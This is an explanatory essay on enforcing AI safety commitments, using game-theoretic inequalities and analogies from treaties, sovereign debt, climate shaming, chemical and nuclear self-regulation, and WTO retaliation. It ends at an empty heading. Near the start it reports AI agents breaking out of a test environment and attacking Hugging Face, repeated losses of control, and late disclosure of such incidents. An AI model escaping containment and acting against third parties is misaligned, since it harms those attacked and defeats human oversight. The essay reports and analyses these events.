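# Reputation, peer pressure and formal penalties in enforcing AI safety commitments

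## What does it take to enforce a safety commitment?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a state about how it will develop or use AI. A developer may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, to report accidents, to guard the model against theft, or to withhold it if nobody can make it safe. Governments have also made promises, mostly about military uses. The best-known commitments date from 2023 or later, and most have no legal force. Research on how to enforce them is new and draws heavily on older work on trade treaties, self-policing industries and the economics of fines.

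A safety commitment binds only if whoever made it would lose more than they gain by breaking it, and the gains can be large. A developer that skips a promised test can release its product sooner, and a state that restrains its own military may fall behind one that does not. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said at a summit on military AI in February 2026 that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by abandoning restraint even though both would prefer that neither did. The newspaper Dawn reported that governments wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

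Breaking a safety commitment can hurt a company in several ways, and a recent case includes most of them. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and with constant oversight. An assurance like that is a *commitment*, whether or not any law backs it.

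A *formal penalty* is a consequence set by a law or treaty, such as a fine, a court order or a ban. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026). An *informal penalty* is a loss that follows a broken promise without any legal order, such as when a business customer switches to another supplier or an engineer turns down a job.

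*Peer pressure* means informal penalties imposed by others in the same position. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, studied the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body then made up of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If five of these companies stopped sharing security findings with the sixth because it had hidden an accident, they would be applying peer pressure.

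*Retaliation* means that the party harmed by a breach withdraws benefits from the party responsible. Hugging Face would have retaliated if it had shut OpenAI out of its platform. The term is used mainly for dealings between states. For example, a member of the World Trade Organization can raise tariffs against a country that harmed it by breaking the rules, but only with the organisation's authorisation. An AI treaty could in principle allow states to retaliate in a similar way by restricting exports of advanced chips.

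Informal penalties depend on an *audience*, the people whose opinion matters to the promise-breaker and who decide whether to act on that opinion. *Pricing Compliance* (Brewster, 2013), a study of reputation in international law, treats a state's reputation as a belief that observers hold and the state cannot directly control. The observers include other governments, judges, investors, campaign groups and voters, who may disagree. OpenAI's audience is just as mixed. A customer who wants a cheap and capable model may not care about an incident that leads a safety researcher to resign.

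### The basic rule

A simple inequality puts these costs together. A party keeps its commitment when

$$B \le pF + R$$

*B* is what the party would gain from a breach, *F* is the formal penalty, *p* is the chance of incurring that penalty, and *R* is the informal loss the party expects. A breach that nobody hears about loses no goodwill, so *R* already includes the chance of discovery. It is the loss if the audience finds out, multiplied by the chance that it does. All four are the party's own estimates when it decides. Some people also keep promises because they think they should, or because they fear the accident a breach could cause, and the simplest way to count these motives is as a smaller *B*.

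Suppose a developer has promised six weeks of outside testing before every release. Skipping the tests would bring in $10 million of early sales but, the developer estimates, cost it $6 million in lost customers and staff. With no law in place, it skips them. A legislature then adds a $10 million fine, which the developer thinks it has a 50% chance of paying. The expected fine of $5 million raises the total cost of skipping the tests to $11 million, so the developer runs them.

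That sum assumes that the fine leaves the $6 million unchanged. Most international lawyers have assumed the same about treaties. Brewster describes the usual view, in which formal remedies add to the reputational damage a state already faces, so a treaty with penalties deters more than one without. Lawyers advising AI companies reason the same way. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, a law firm's note to clients, lists state enforcement along with "losses of goodwill amongst the AI-using public".

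But *R* may depend on *F*. Suppose customers feel that the fine is punishment enough, and informal costs fall to $4 million. The total is $9 million, and the developer goes back to skipping the tests. If customers instead take the fine as a sign that the promise was serious, and informal costs rise to $8 million, the total is $13 million. The fine has then raised the total by more than its own $5 million.

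A penalty weakens a commitment whenever it reduces the reputational damage from a breach (*R*) by more than the expected fine (*pF*). The smaller the fine, the smaller the fall in *R* needed to offset it. California's AI safety law caps its penalty at $1 million per violation. If a company has a 50% chance of paying the maximum, the penalty adds $500,000 to the expected cost of a breach, which a modest softening of public opinion could cancel.

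Brewster argues that remedies can lower the reputational cost of a breach, while Scott Baker and Albert Choi, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *Paper on Formal and Informal Sanctions in Consumer Protection*, argue that formal sanctions can make informal ones easier to impose. Most AI commitments began without formal penalties, so the central question in deciding how to enforce them is whether adding such penalties would change the reputational cost of a breach, and in which direction.

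### The commitments made so far

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the US government in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have experts attack new models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect model weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground, but the document has no penalty clause for breaking them.

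Sixteen organisations from several continents, including China's Zhipu.ai, made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies.

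California then made these frameworks legally binding. Its legislators found that the major developers already published them voluntarily but that not all reported consistently enough to protect the public. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework and comply with it. A developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and a model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The developer still writes its own framework, but *F* has been above zero since the law took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

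The European Union, by contrast, began with a binding AI Act and added a voluntary code afterwards. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a developer of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, may sign and follow the code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. A developer that does not sign has the same duties and must prove compliance some other way. Meta, which signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, is not on the Commission's list of signatories. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reported that the Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for new models in 2026 and for existing ones in 2027.

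States have promised less to one another. The United States announced a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. Endorsing it adds no obligation under international law, according to Steene and Jenks (2023) in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped draft the declaration. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

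A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has lost support. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 document, but many governments did not sign its 2026 successor, even though it carries no penalties. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 endorsements, with neither the United States nor China among them. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45.

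| Commitment | Date | Parties | Legal penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 organisations at first | None |
| Developers' safety frameworks | Voluntary at first; a legal duty in California since January 2026 | Individual developers | None when voluntary; SB 53 penalties for large developers in California |
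| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | 21 companies, plus xAI for the safety chapter only | None for leaving the code; the AI Act duties behind it are binding |
| California's SB 53 | Enacted September 2025, in force January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Declarations on military AI | 2023 to 2026 | 54 states (US-led declaration), 45 states (REAIM 2026) | None |

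### Detecting a breach, judging it and making it costly

Enforcement requires someone to discover a breach, someone to decide that it was one, and some consequence for the developer. A call for tougher enforcement can mean strengthening any of the three. The probability *p* covers the first two. If outsiders discover half of all breaches and a court recognises half of those, *p* is one in four. The $10 million fine from the earlier example then has an expected cost of $2.5 million, the total cost of a breach drops to $8.5 million, and the developer skips its tests even though the fine is the same size.

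Detection has been poor. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has since admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state accuses it of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes a series of breakouts that AI firms disclosed weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Late disclosure reduces *R* as well as *p*, because an audience cannot punish a company for an incident it has not heard about.

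Judging whether a company has kept a commitment can be hard even when the facts are known. To score companies on the White House commitments, Wang and colleagues had to turn eight loosely worded promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, because the original wording gave no test of whether a company had done enough. One promise was to go on "empowering trust and safety teams", and reasonable people could disagree about what would break it. The researchers also used only what companies had published, so a zero meant they had found no public evidence of compliance and didn't prove that the company broke the promise.

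International lawyers call a version of this problem "auto-interpretation". With no tribunal, each government decides for itself whether another has broken a treaty. Brewster notes that a state that retaliates without an authoritative ruling may look as if it is breaching the treaty too, which damages its own reputation. Under SB 53, a court decides whether a developer has committed a violation, but only the attorney general can bring the case. The court would also be applying a framework that the developer wrote, so if the framework is vague, the court has little to rule on.

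A breach can also be known and undisputed and still have no consequences for the company, as when a White House signatory drops a promise its customers never cared about. But a company can face legal action over a promise that has no penalty clause. California is suing OpenAI under the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, partly on the grounds that the company's safety assurances misled people. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. If the state wins, a voluntary assurance will have led to a formal penalty (*F*) even though it didn't specify one.

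Governor Gavin Newsom's proposals of 18 November 2026 would have independent testers examine models throughout training and deployment, have California set the baseline standards instead of the companies, and let officials order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are recommendations so far. The shutdown power would depend heavily on the testing, because officials would need to know that a model was dangerous before they could act. In July, the attack on Hugging Face ran for two and a half days, and OpenAI says it did not know that there was anything to shut down.

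## When do reputation and peer pressure hold promises in place?

Where no formal penalty applies, whether a promise holds depends entirely on *R*, the expected informal loss from breaking it. The gain from a breach is usually immediate, while the loss is spread over years as customers, partners and rivals avoid whoever broke the promise. Game theorists compare the two using a *repeated game*, a model in which the same parties deal with each other many times and remember how each behaved.

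### The repeated game

Suppose several AI developers agree to run safety tests before every release and to share their security findings. Cooperation is worth *v* to each of them in every period. A developer that skips its tests gains *g* once, and from the next period on the others refuse to cooperate with it. Next year's losses matter less to it than today's, so it multiplies a loss one period away by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. It multiplies a loss two periods away by *d* twice, and so on. If the others never forgive it, its losses add up to

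$$dv + d^2v + d^3v + \dots = \frac{dv}{1-d}$$

and it keeps its promise when

$$g \le \frac{dv}{1-d}$$

Suppose *g* is $30 million and *v* is $10 million. If *d* is 0.8, future cooperation is worth $40 million and the developer runs its tests. If *d* is 0.7, cooperation is worth only about $23 million and the developer skips them. The threshold is 0.75, so a fairly small drop in how much a developer cares about the future can lead it to break its promise.

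A technology race lowers *d* because *d* depends on the chance that the relationship will last, as well as on the developer's impatience. A developer might discount next year's losses by 10% out of impatience and see a 10% chance that the race will be over by then, with one company so far ahead that it no longer needs its rivals' goodwill. Its *d* is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and cooperation is worth about $43 million. If it instead puts the chance of the race ending at 25% a year, *d* drops to about 0.68 and cooperation is worth about $21 million, less than the developer would gain by skipping the tests.

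A race also raises *g*, since a few months' lead is worth more when the leader may keep it for good. Even at *d* = 0.8, a gain of $50 million would outweigh the $40 million loss. *v* also falls when a developer expects its rivals to break their own promises soon, because it then has little cooperation left to lose.

These calculations assume that the others stay away forever, which game theorists call the *grim strategy*. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, could point to few if any cases in which states had responded to a breach by scrapping a treaty and refusing to make a similar one. Exclusion also hurts those who impose it. In their example, oil-producing states agree to limit output and to abandon the deal for good if anyone cheats. One government overproduces to pay for putting down a rebellion, and the others carry out their threat. After a while,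 the cheating government has lost more than it gained, and everyone would earn more by restoring the limits. A government that expects this has no reason to believe the threat of permanent exclusion.

Downs and Jones put more weight on another explanation, that governments choose penalties mild enough to allow an occasional breach because they know they may want to break a rule themselves in hard times.

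A promise is harder to sustain if rivals eventually forgive a breach. At *d* = 0.8, six periods of exclusion would cost the developer $29.5 million and seven would cost it $31.6 million. Its rivals would therefore have to exclude it for seven periods to deter a breach worth $30 million, and they too would go without its security findings during that time.

### What an audience learns from a broken promise

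The repeated game takes the loss *v* as given, and Guzman (2006), in *Reputation and International Law*, explains where it comes from. He assumes that states care only about their own interests and have no particular wish to obey the law. A good reputation is still worth having, because a state can get more in return for its promises when others believe them. Other states estimate how much it will give up to keep its word, and they revise that estimate when its behaviour surprises them.

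Suppose observers expect a state with a good reputation to keep any promise with a burden of up to 20, and a state with a bad reputation to keep any promise with a burden of up to 5. If the burden is only 3, both will keep the promise, and observers learn nothing. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. If the burden is 12, a trusted state that breaks the promise loses standing, and a distrusted state that keeps it gains some. If the burden is 40, observers expect even the trusted state to break the promise, so the breach does little harm to its reputation. Guzman gives the example of a government that neglects an environmental treaty because civil war has made parts of the country unsafe for its inspectors.

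On this account, reputation works best on promises that require a moderate sacrifice. An AI developer earns little trust by promising what it was going to do anyway, and it may lose little by breaking a promise that requires a very large sacrifice. The Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too risky may be an example of the latter. A breach would barely surprise customers and investors if they assume that no company would shelve its best model while rivals released theirs.

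Guzman also assumes that observers know how much a party gives up by keeping a promise, which he calls a strong assumption. It is doubtful for AI, because when a developer delays a release, outsiders can seldom tell whether it gave up millions of dollars for safety or needed the time to fix its product.

### How far a bad reputation spreads

Downs and Jones doubt that a state has a single reputation that a breach anywhere damages everywhere, though many writers on treaties have assumed so. They argue that the same government often keeps some treaties much more reliably than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore the difference. They compare judging a state to judging a teenager you hired to build a website. If he is a stranger and botches the job, you may decide that he is untrustworthy and cancel your plan to have him look after your house, but if you have known him for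 years, you conclude only that he is bad at programming.

They argue that a breach should lower trust only in agreements that are exposed to the same kind of shocks as the broken one and that the state values no more highly. When they wrote, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but had paid its bills to NATO, the Western military alliance. Officials in each organisation dealt with the United States according to its record there.

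By the second test, major partners need not worry when a state breaks a promise to a minor partner, since the state presumably values them more, but all lesser partners should worry when it breaks a promise to a major one. Reputation therefore protects major partners better than minor ones, at least in agreements such as trade deals, where a state can cheat one partner and not another. A developer that breaks its word to a small research group may likewise lose no credibility with its largest customers.

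Guzman replies that separate reputations can make some promises stronger. If only a country's conduct on trade affects its reputation on trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more. A country that wants more trade deals but no more environmental ones will then guard its trade reputation and neglect its environmental one. His point is sound, but it also implies that a developer's reputation for safety will restrain it only if it expects to need that reputation for something it wants, such as government contracts, cautious business customers or staff who care about safety.

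In his later book, Guzman compared the reputational damage from a breach to the ripples from a stone dropped in a lake, which weaken as they spread. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, answered that a breach in one area can raise trust in another. For example, a newly elected Green government might break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules, and observers would reasonably expect it to keep environmental treaties better than the last government did.

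Her larger objection is that decisions are made by governments, which leave office, rather than by states. A government with two years left will count only the cooperation it would lose in those two years, which means a low *d* in the repeated game. The same government may care about its country's reputation in its first year and much less in an election year. A chief executive who expects to leave soon after a launch has a similar reason to discount damage to the company's reputation.

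Changes of government also affect what observers conclude. Brewster uses the example of the widely held view that President George W. Bush's administration hurt the American reputation by its treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay. If foreign governments blamed that administration, the next president could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents wide discretion in wartime, no president could do much about it, so none would have much reason to try. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, starts from research showing that individual leaders acquire their own reputations. But the paper is about how leaders behave in crises, and a reputation for toughness may have little to do with keeping treaties.

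Brewster sees a further problem when an agreement protects something everyone shares, such as the climate. Members who expel a country for missing its emissions target lose whatever reductions it was still making. They usually do better to keep the country in, and may even offer it help or an easier target. Some AI safety measures raise the same problem. If rivals stopped sharing security findings with a careless developer, its models would be easier to steal or misuse, and the public would bear part of the risk.

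She also objects that Guzman offers no good way to measure reputational losses. Without one, a theorist can use reputation to explain why a state kept a treaty and stronger motives to explain why it broke one, so no evidence could prove the theory wrong. Foreign debt is one of the few fields where researchers can put figures on these losses.

### What happened to governments that defaulted

Lenders have few legal means of making a foreign government pay. For centuries courts would seldom hear cases against foreign governments, and even now creditors can seize little of a government's property abroad. Yet Tomz and Wright (2013), in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default*, calculated that governments with foreign debts had spent only 18% of the time in default since 1820.

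The usual explanation for why governments repay their debts is that they fear losing access to credit, and the early record fits it well. According to Michael Tomz's book on three centuries of lending (Tomz 2007), of 16 governments that defaulted between 1820 and 1870, only Greece managed to borrow again while still in default, and only after Britain, France and Russia guaranteed the loan. *The Puzzle of Cooperation in International Debt* summarizes the book as finding surprisingly little sign that creditors had threatened military force, imposed trade sanctions or conspired to cut off defaulters. Each lender seems to have judged the borrower's record and protected its own money. Other economic historians count cases in which outside powers used military pressure or took control of a defaulter's finances, so reputation was not always the only thing enforcing repayment.

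Recent defaulters have found credit sooner. In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) traced 54,881 loans and bonds from private foreign lenders to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. About two thirds of defaulting governments borrowed from at least one such lender within a year, and the median wait was nine months. Earlier studies put the median at three to seven years, but they relied on total debt, which can fall while a government takes out new loans if it repays old ones faster.

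But after a default, more than half of a government's private foreign creditors never lent to it again, and those who did were disproportionately specialists in troubled borrowers. Other lenders replaced the ones who left, but on a smaller scale. New credit fell by 53% on average, and by about 90% in the fourth year. Governments typically took more than a decade to recover fully. Graf von Luckner and Horn calculate that, in standard models, nine months of exclusion would be far too short to explain why governments repay as often as they do. A partial loss of credit that lasts ten years comes closer to explaining it.

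Some of the fall in credit may have causes other than broken trust. Governments usually default when their economies are in trouble, and lenders avoid troubled economies anyway. Graf von Luckner and Horn use detailed statistical controls to separate the effect of broken trust from that of a weak economy. In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt compared rival explanations for default in developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2015. He found that reputation and spillovers from other countries mattered most, and that the evidence for punishment or domestic politics was less convincing.

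The threat of losing access to credit also deters only a government that needs to borrow. Kehoe and Cole (1997), in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, point out that a government able to save well enough regardless of its repayment record benefits only briefly from bankers' goodwill, which is not enough to sustain lending. Likewise, the threat of a bad reputation among rivals does not deter a developer that could still hire, raise money and buy chips.

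### Shaming under the Paris Agreement

Debt repayment is unusually easy to judge, because a government either makes a payment or misses it. The Paris Agreement on climate change is more like an AI safety commitment. Each country sets its own target, and many will meet it only in part. There are no fines for missing a target, so enforcement depends largely on criticism.

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, tested whether criticism from abroad would reduce the US government's support at home. In 2018 they asked 2,884 American adults to imagine that the United States had joined a climate agreement and pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 25%. Each participant read one of three outcomes, chosen at random: the government passed no new laws, passed laws that cut emissions by 5%, or made the full 25% cut. Half of the participants also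 read that many countries said the United States "should be ashamed of itself". Everyone then said whether they approved of what the government had done.

| What the government did | Approval without shaming | Approval with shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Foreign criticism mattered most when people had not already made up their minds. Doing nothing was so unpopular on its own that criticism could hardly lower approval further. When there was no criticism, most people gave the government credit for making a fifth of the cut it had promised, and making the full 25% cut would have raised approval by only 9 points. When other countries criticised only a shortfall, keeping the whole promise raised approval by about 30 points.

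Many failures to keep AI safety commitments would fall into this middle category. A developer that publishes a thin test report, or runs three of the five tests it described, has partly kept its commitment, and most people will not know how much is missing unless a rival or an expert tells them.

An apology removed much of the damage from shaming. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the government admitted that its critics were right and promised to do more. The damage after a 5% cut fell from 22 points to 8. When the government instead told 1,214 other people that foreigners had no right to meddle, the damage fell only to 16 points. The apology required only another promise from the government, and nobody has tested how often the public would accept such an apology.

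In a fourth experiment in January 2021, Tingley and Tomz varied who did the criticising. Shaming by American allies had about the same effect as shaming by other countries. The audience's politics made more difference. Criticism of the 5% cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans.

Tingley and Tomz measured opinions about an imaginary policy, and they told every participant in the shaming group about the criticism. Real voters may never hear of such criticism or may care more about other things on election day. The people who negotiate climate policy do seem to take shaming seriously. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can Be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports a survey of more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for the UN climate conferences. Of these, 77% supported using the agreement's reporting system to compare countries' efforts,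 and 57% expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect. But the respondents have a stake in the process, and their forecast doesn't show that any government has cut emissions because of shaming.

### Two industries after a disaster

Companies can punish each other in ways that governments can't, because an industry body can make membership valuable and then revoke it. Two American industries each set up such a body after a disaster, but the powers backing the two bodies were very different.

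In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary killed thousands of people in Bhopal. The accident damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. A few years later the American chemical manufacturers' association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with local communities, and required its members to sign up. In the programme's first decade, companies largely reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

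Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care program using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business from 1987 to 1996. Within a given line of business, dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox interpret this to mean that companies could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing the work. Members had reason to want each other to behave, since another Bhopal would hurt them all, but no single company gained enough from disciplining another to make it worthwhile.

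Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, accounted for existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't, and still found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. Their companion study of industrial accidents, however, found that membership made accidents considerably less likely. An explosion makes the news the same day and reminds people of Bhopal in a way that a gradual rise in emissions does not, which may be why the same companies, under the same voluntary codes, did better on accidents than on pollution.

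In the 2000s the association began to require outside auditors to certify members' management systems. The data in both pollution studies end before that change, so neither can show whether it helped. Certification addresses one weakness of the original scheme, that companies assessed themselves. But the auditors check a company's procedures, and a company with good procedures on paper can still pollute.

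In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees (1994) called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident, even at the worst-run plant in the country, could have turned the public and the government against all the companies.

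The institute sends teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, to inspect every plant. It grades their findings and keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare when they meet. For a proud engineer-manager, a poor grade is a real penalty when the only people who fully understand it can see it. The industry's own insurer covered only members of the institute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that could close a plant, backed up the institute.

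Peer pressure still failed with a stubborn member. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not fix the problems. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then took its criticisms to the company's directors, and its top executives left. Rees concludes that the institute's influence depended on the regulator behind it.

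The evidence that the institute improved safety is weaker than King and Lenox's evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator joined the institute, so researchers have no nonmembers to compare them with. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which must explain some of the later improvement in safety.

### Four conditions

These cases suggest four conditions for informal enforcement: the audience can see a breach, its members agree on what counts as one, other companies or states share the disgrace when one misbehaves, and exclusion hurts the violator. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each case met these conditions.

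| Case | Visible breach | Agreement on what counts | Shared disgrace | Exclusion hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign debt | Yes, a missed payment | Mostly, though lenders may accept a good excuse | Hardly needed, since lenders act to protect themselves | Yes, new credit falls by about half |
| Paris Agreement | Yes, if the news reaches voters | Not when a country partly complies | Little | No, and it would defeat the purpose |
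| Responsible Care, early years | Accidents yes, daily practice no | Codes left room for interpretation | Yes, after Bhopal | No, members faced little risk of expulsion |
| Nuclear operators | Yes, to inspectors | Yes, through common grades | Yes, after Three Mile Island | Yes, through insurance and the regulator |

The repeated game shows why a weakness in one condition is hard to make up elsewhere. Let *q* be the chance that the audience discovers a breach and *s* the share of cooperation that the promise-breaker then loses, because not everyone will agree that it broke its word or be willing to act. The promise now holds when

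$$g \le qs\,\frac{dv}{1-d}$$

The developer whose future cooperation was worth $40 million could gain $30 million by skipping its tests. If *q* and *s* are both 0.9, it expects to lose $32.4 million by doing so and keeps its promise. If both are 0.8, it expects to lose $25.6 million and breaks its promise, even though the audience notices four breaches in five and withdraws four fifths of its cooperation when it does.

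Shared disgrace raises *s* because it gives peers a reason to punish even when punishing has downsides for them. Lenders don't need that reason, since refusing a bad borrower saves them money. Rival AI developers might need it, because cutting off a careless competitor takes effort and means losing whatever that competitor would have shared.

But shared disgrace can also lower *q*. Companies that would all suffer from a scandal have a motive to deal with it quietly or hide it. The nuclear operators kept their grades secret partly so that plant staff would speak frankly to inspectors, and the public could tolerate that secrecy because the commission had its own inspectors. If AI developers set up a similar body with no outside inspector, only the people with the most to lose from revealing a breach would know about it.

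## What has trade retaliation achieved?

A regulator that could close a plant backed the peer pressure among American nuclear operators. Governments have no regulator above them, but in trade they have built a partial substitute. Since the late 1940s they have promised one another, among other things, to keep tariffs below agreed limits. Until 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that broke such a promise had little to fear beyond whatever its trading partners chose to do. Since then, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), it has also faced authorised retaliation. In terms of the basic rule, GATT relied almost entirely on *R*, and the WTO added *pF*.

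The comparison is imperfect because the WTO also brought services and intellectual property under its rules and took in many more countries. But few other treaties have produced so many disputes for researchers to count.

### From a veto to a timetable

A GATT member with a complaint could ask for a panel of trade experts to hear it. But GATT worked by consensus, which included the accused country, so that country could refuse a panel, block the panel's report or veto a request to retaliate. GATT members authorised retaliation only once, in 1952, for the Netherlands against the United States. Even so, the legal scholar Robert Hudec found that GATT resolved about 80% of its cases successfully (cited in Davis, 2016, *Deterring Disputes*).

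A long dispute over bananas shows what the WTO changed. In 1993 the European Union adopted a system of tariffs, quotas and licences that favoured bananas from former colonies in Africa, the Caribbean and the Pacific over Latin American ones. Latin American exporters won GATT rulings on European banana policy in 1993 and 1994, but the losing side blocked both from taking effect. In 1996 Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and the United States brought a new complaint at the WTO. The United States exported almost no bananas, but the fruit company Chiquita had asked the American government to act.

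A WTO case begins with consultations, in which the two sides have 60 days to settle. If they fail, the complainant can insist on a panel, which has about six months to report. Either side may then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing group of judges. Members adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. According to Sattler, Spilker and Bernauer (2010), in *Dispute Settlement as Rule Clarification or Enforcement?*, the timetable allows up to a year for a case, plus three or four months if there is an appeal. In September 1997 the Appellate Body ruled against the EU.

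The losing side then gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no more than 15 months. The EU had until the start of 1999 and used the time to write new banana rules, which the complainants thought no better than the old ones. This exposed a gap in the WTO's procedures. One article lets a panel check whether a new policy complies, and another lets the winner ask to retaliate, but Taylor (2017) points out in *Beyond Retaliation* that neither refers to the other. WTO members had to work out for themselves that the check should come first.

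If the two sides disagree about how much retaliation is fair, arbitrators decide. In the dispute over bananas, the United States asked to retaliate against $520 million of European exports a year. In April 1999 the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million, and the United States put 100% duties on a list of European goods that included handbags and bath products. The two sides reached a deal in 2001 and the duties ended, but lawsuits continued until a broader settlement in 2009.

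### Equivalent, and no more

Article 22.4 of the WTO's dispute rules requires retaliation to be "equivalent to the level of the nullification or impairment", meaning the trade benefits the complainant has lost. The arbitrators in the banana dispute compared Europe's imports under the disputed rules with what they would probably have been under lawful ones. They refused to count the American fertiliser and machinery that Latin American growers might have bought if they had sold more bananas. They accepted that retaliation exists to induce compliance but found nothing in the rules to justify countermeasures "of a punitive nature".

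According to *Trade Agreements and Enforcement* (Bown and Reynolds, 2017), later arbitrators mostly took the same approach, although the WTO has separate rules for some subsidies. The economic rationale is that when a large country taxes imports, foreign exporters have to accept lower prices and so bear part of the tax. Retaliation of equal size removes the country's gain from this, but not what the tariff is worth at home, such as the votes of the people whose jobs it protects.

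Nor does the WTO award compensation for past harm. The loser pays only if it still refuses to comply after the reasonable period has run out. Suppose an unlawful tariff is worth *b* a year to the government that imposes it, and retaliation would cost that government *h* a year, starting after *T* years of litigation. If *d* is again the weight it gives to next year compared with this one, keeping the tariff for good pays when

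$$\frac{b}{1-d} > \frac{d^{T}h}{1-d}, \quad \text{or simply} \quad b > d^{T}h$$

If *d* is 0.9 and litigation takes three years, a government facing $100 million a year in retaliation will keep any tariff worth more than about $73 million a year to it. If litigation takes five years, that threshold drops to $59 million. A government that wants only three years of protection can drop the tariff at the deadline and face no retaliation. A developer would be in the same position if its only penalty for skipping safety tests began after a slow court had ruled, and only if it still refused to run them.

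Some governments have used the years before a ruling to break trade rules without penalty. In March 2002 the United States put special tariffs on steel to help a struggling industry and keep an election promise. Joshua Bolten, then a senior official, told Davis that the administration had expected other countries to challenge the tariffs as a violation. The United States withdrew them in December 2003, after losing the case, and owed nothing for the exports that foreign steelmakers had lost in the meantime.

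Oddly, governments don't commit temporary breaches of trade rules more often. Taylor cites the trade lawyer Mark Wu, who has tried to explain why. The formal penalty can't be the reason, because it is zero for a temporary breach. The reason might be reputation, respect for the law, or fear that everyone else would start doing the same.

### Threats and stigma

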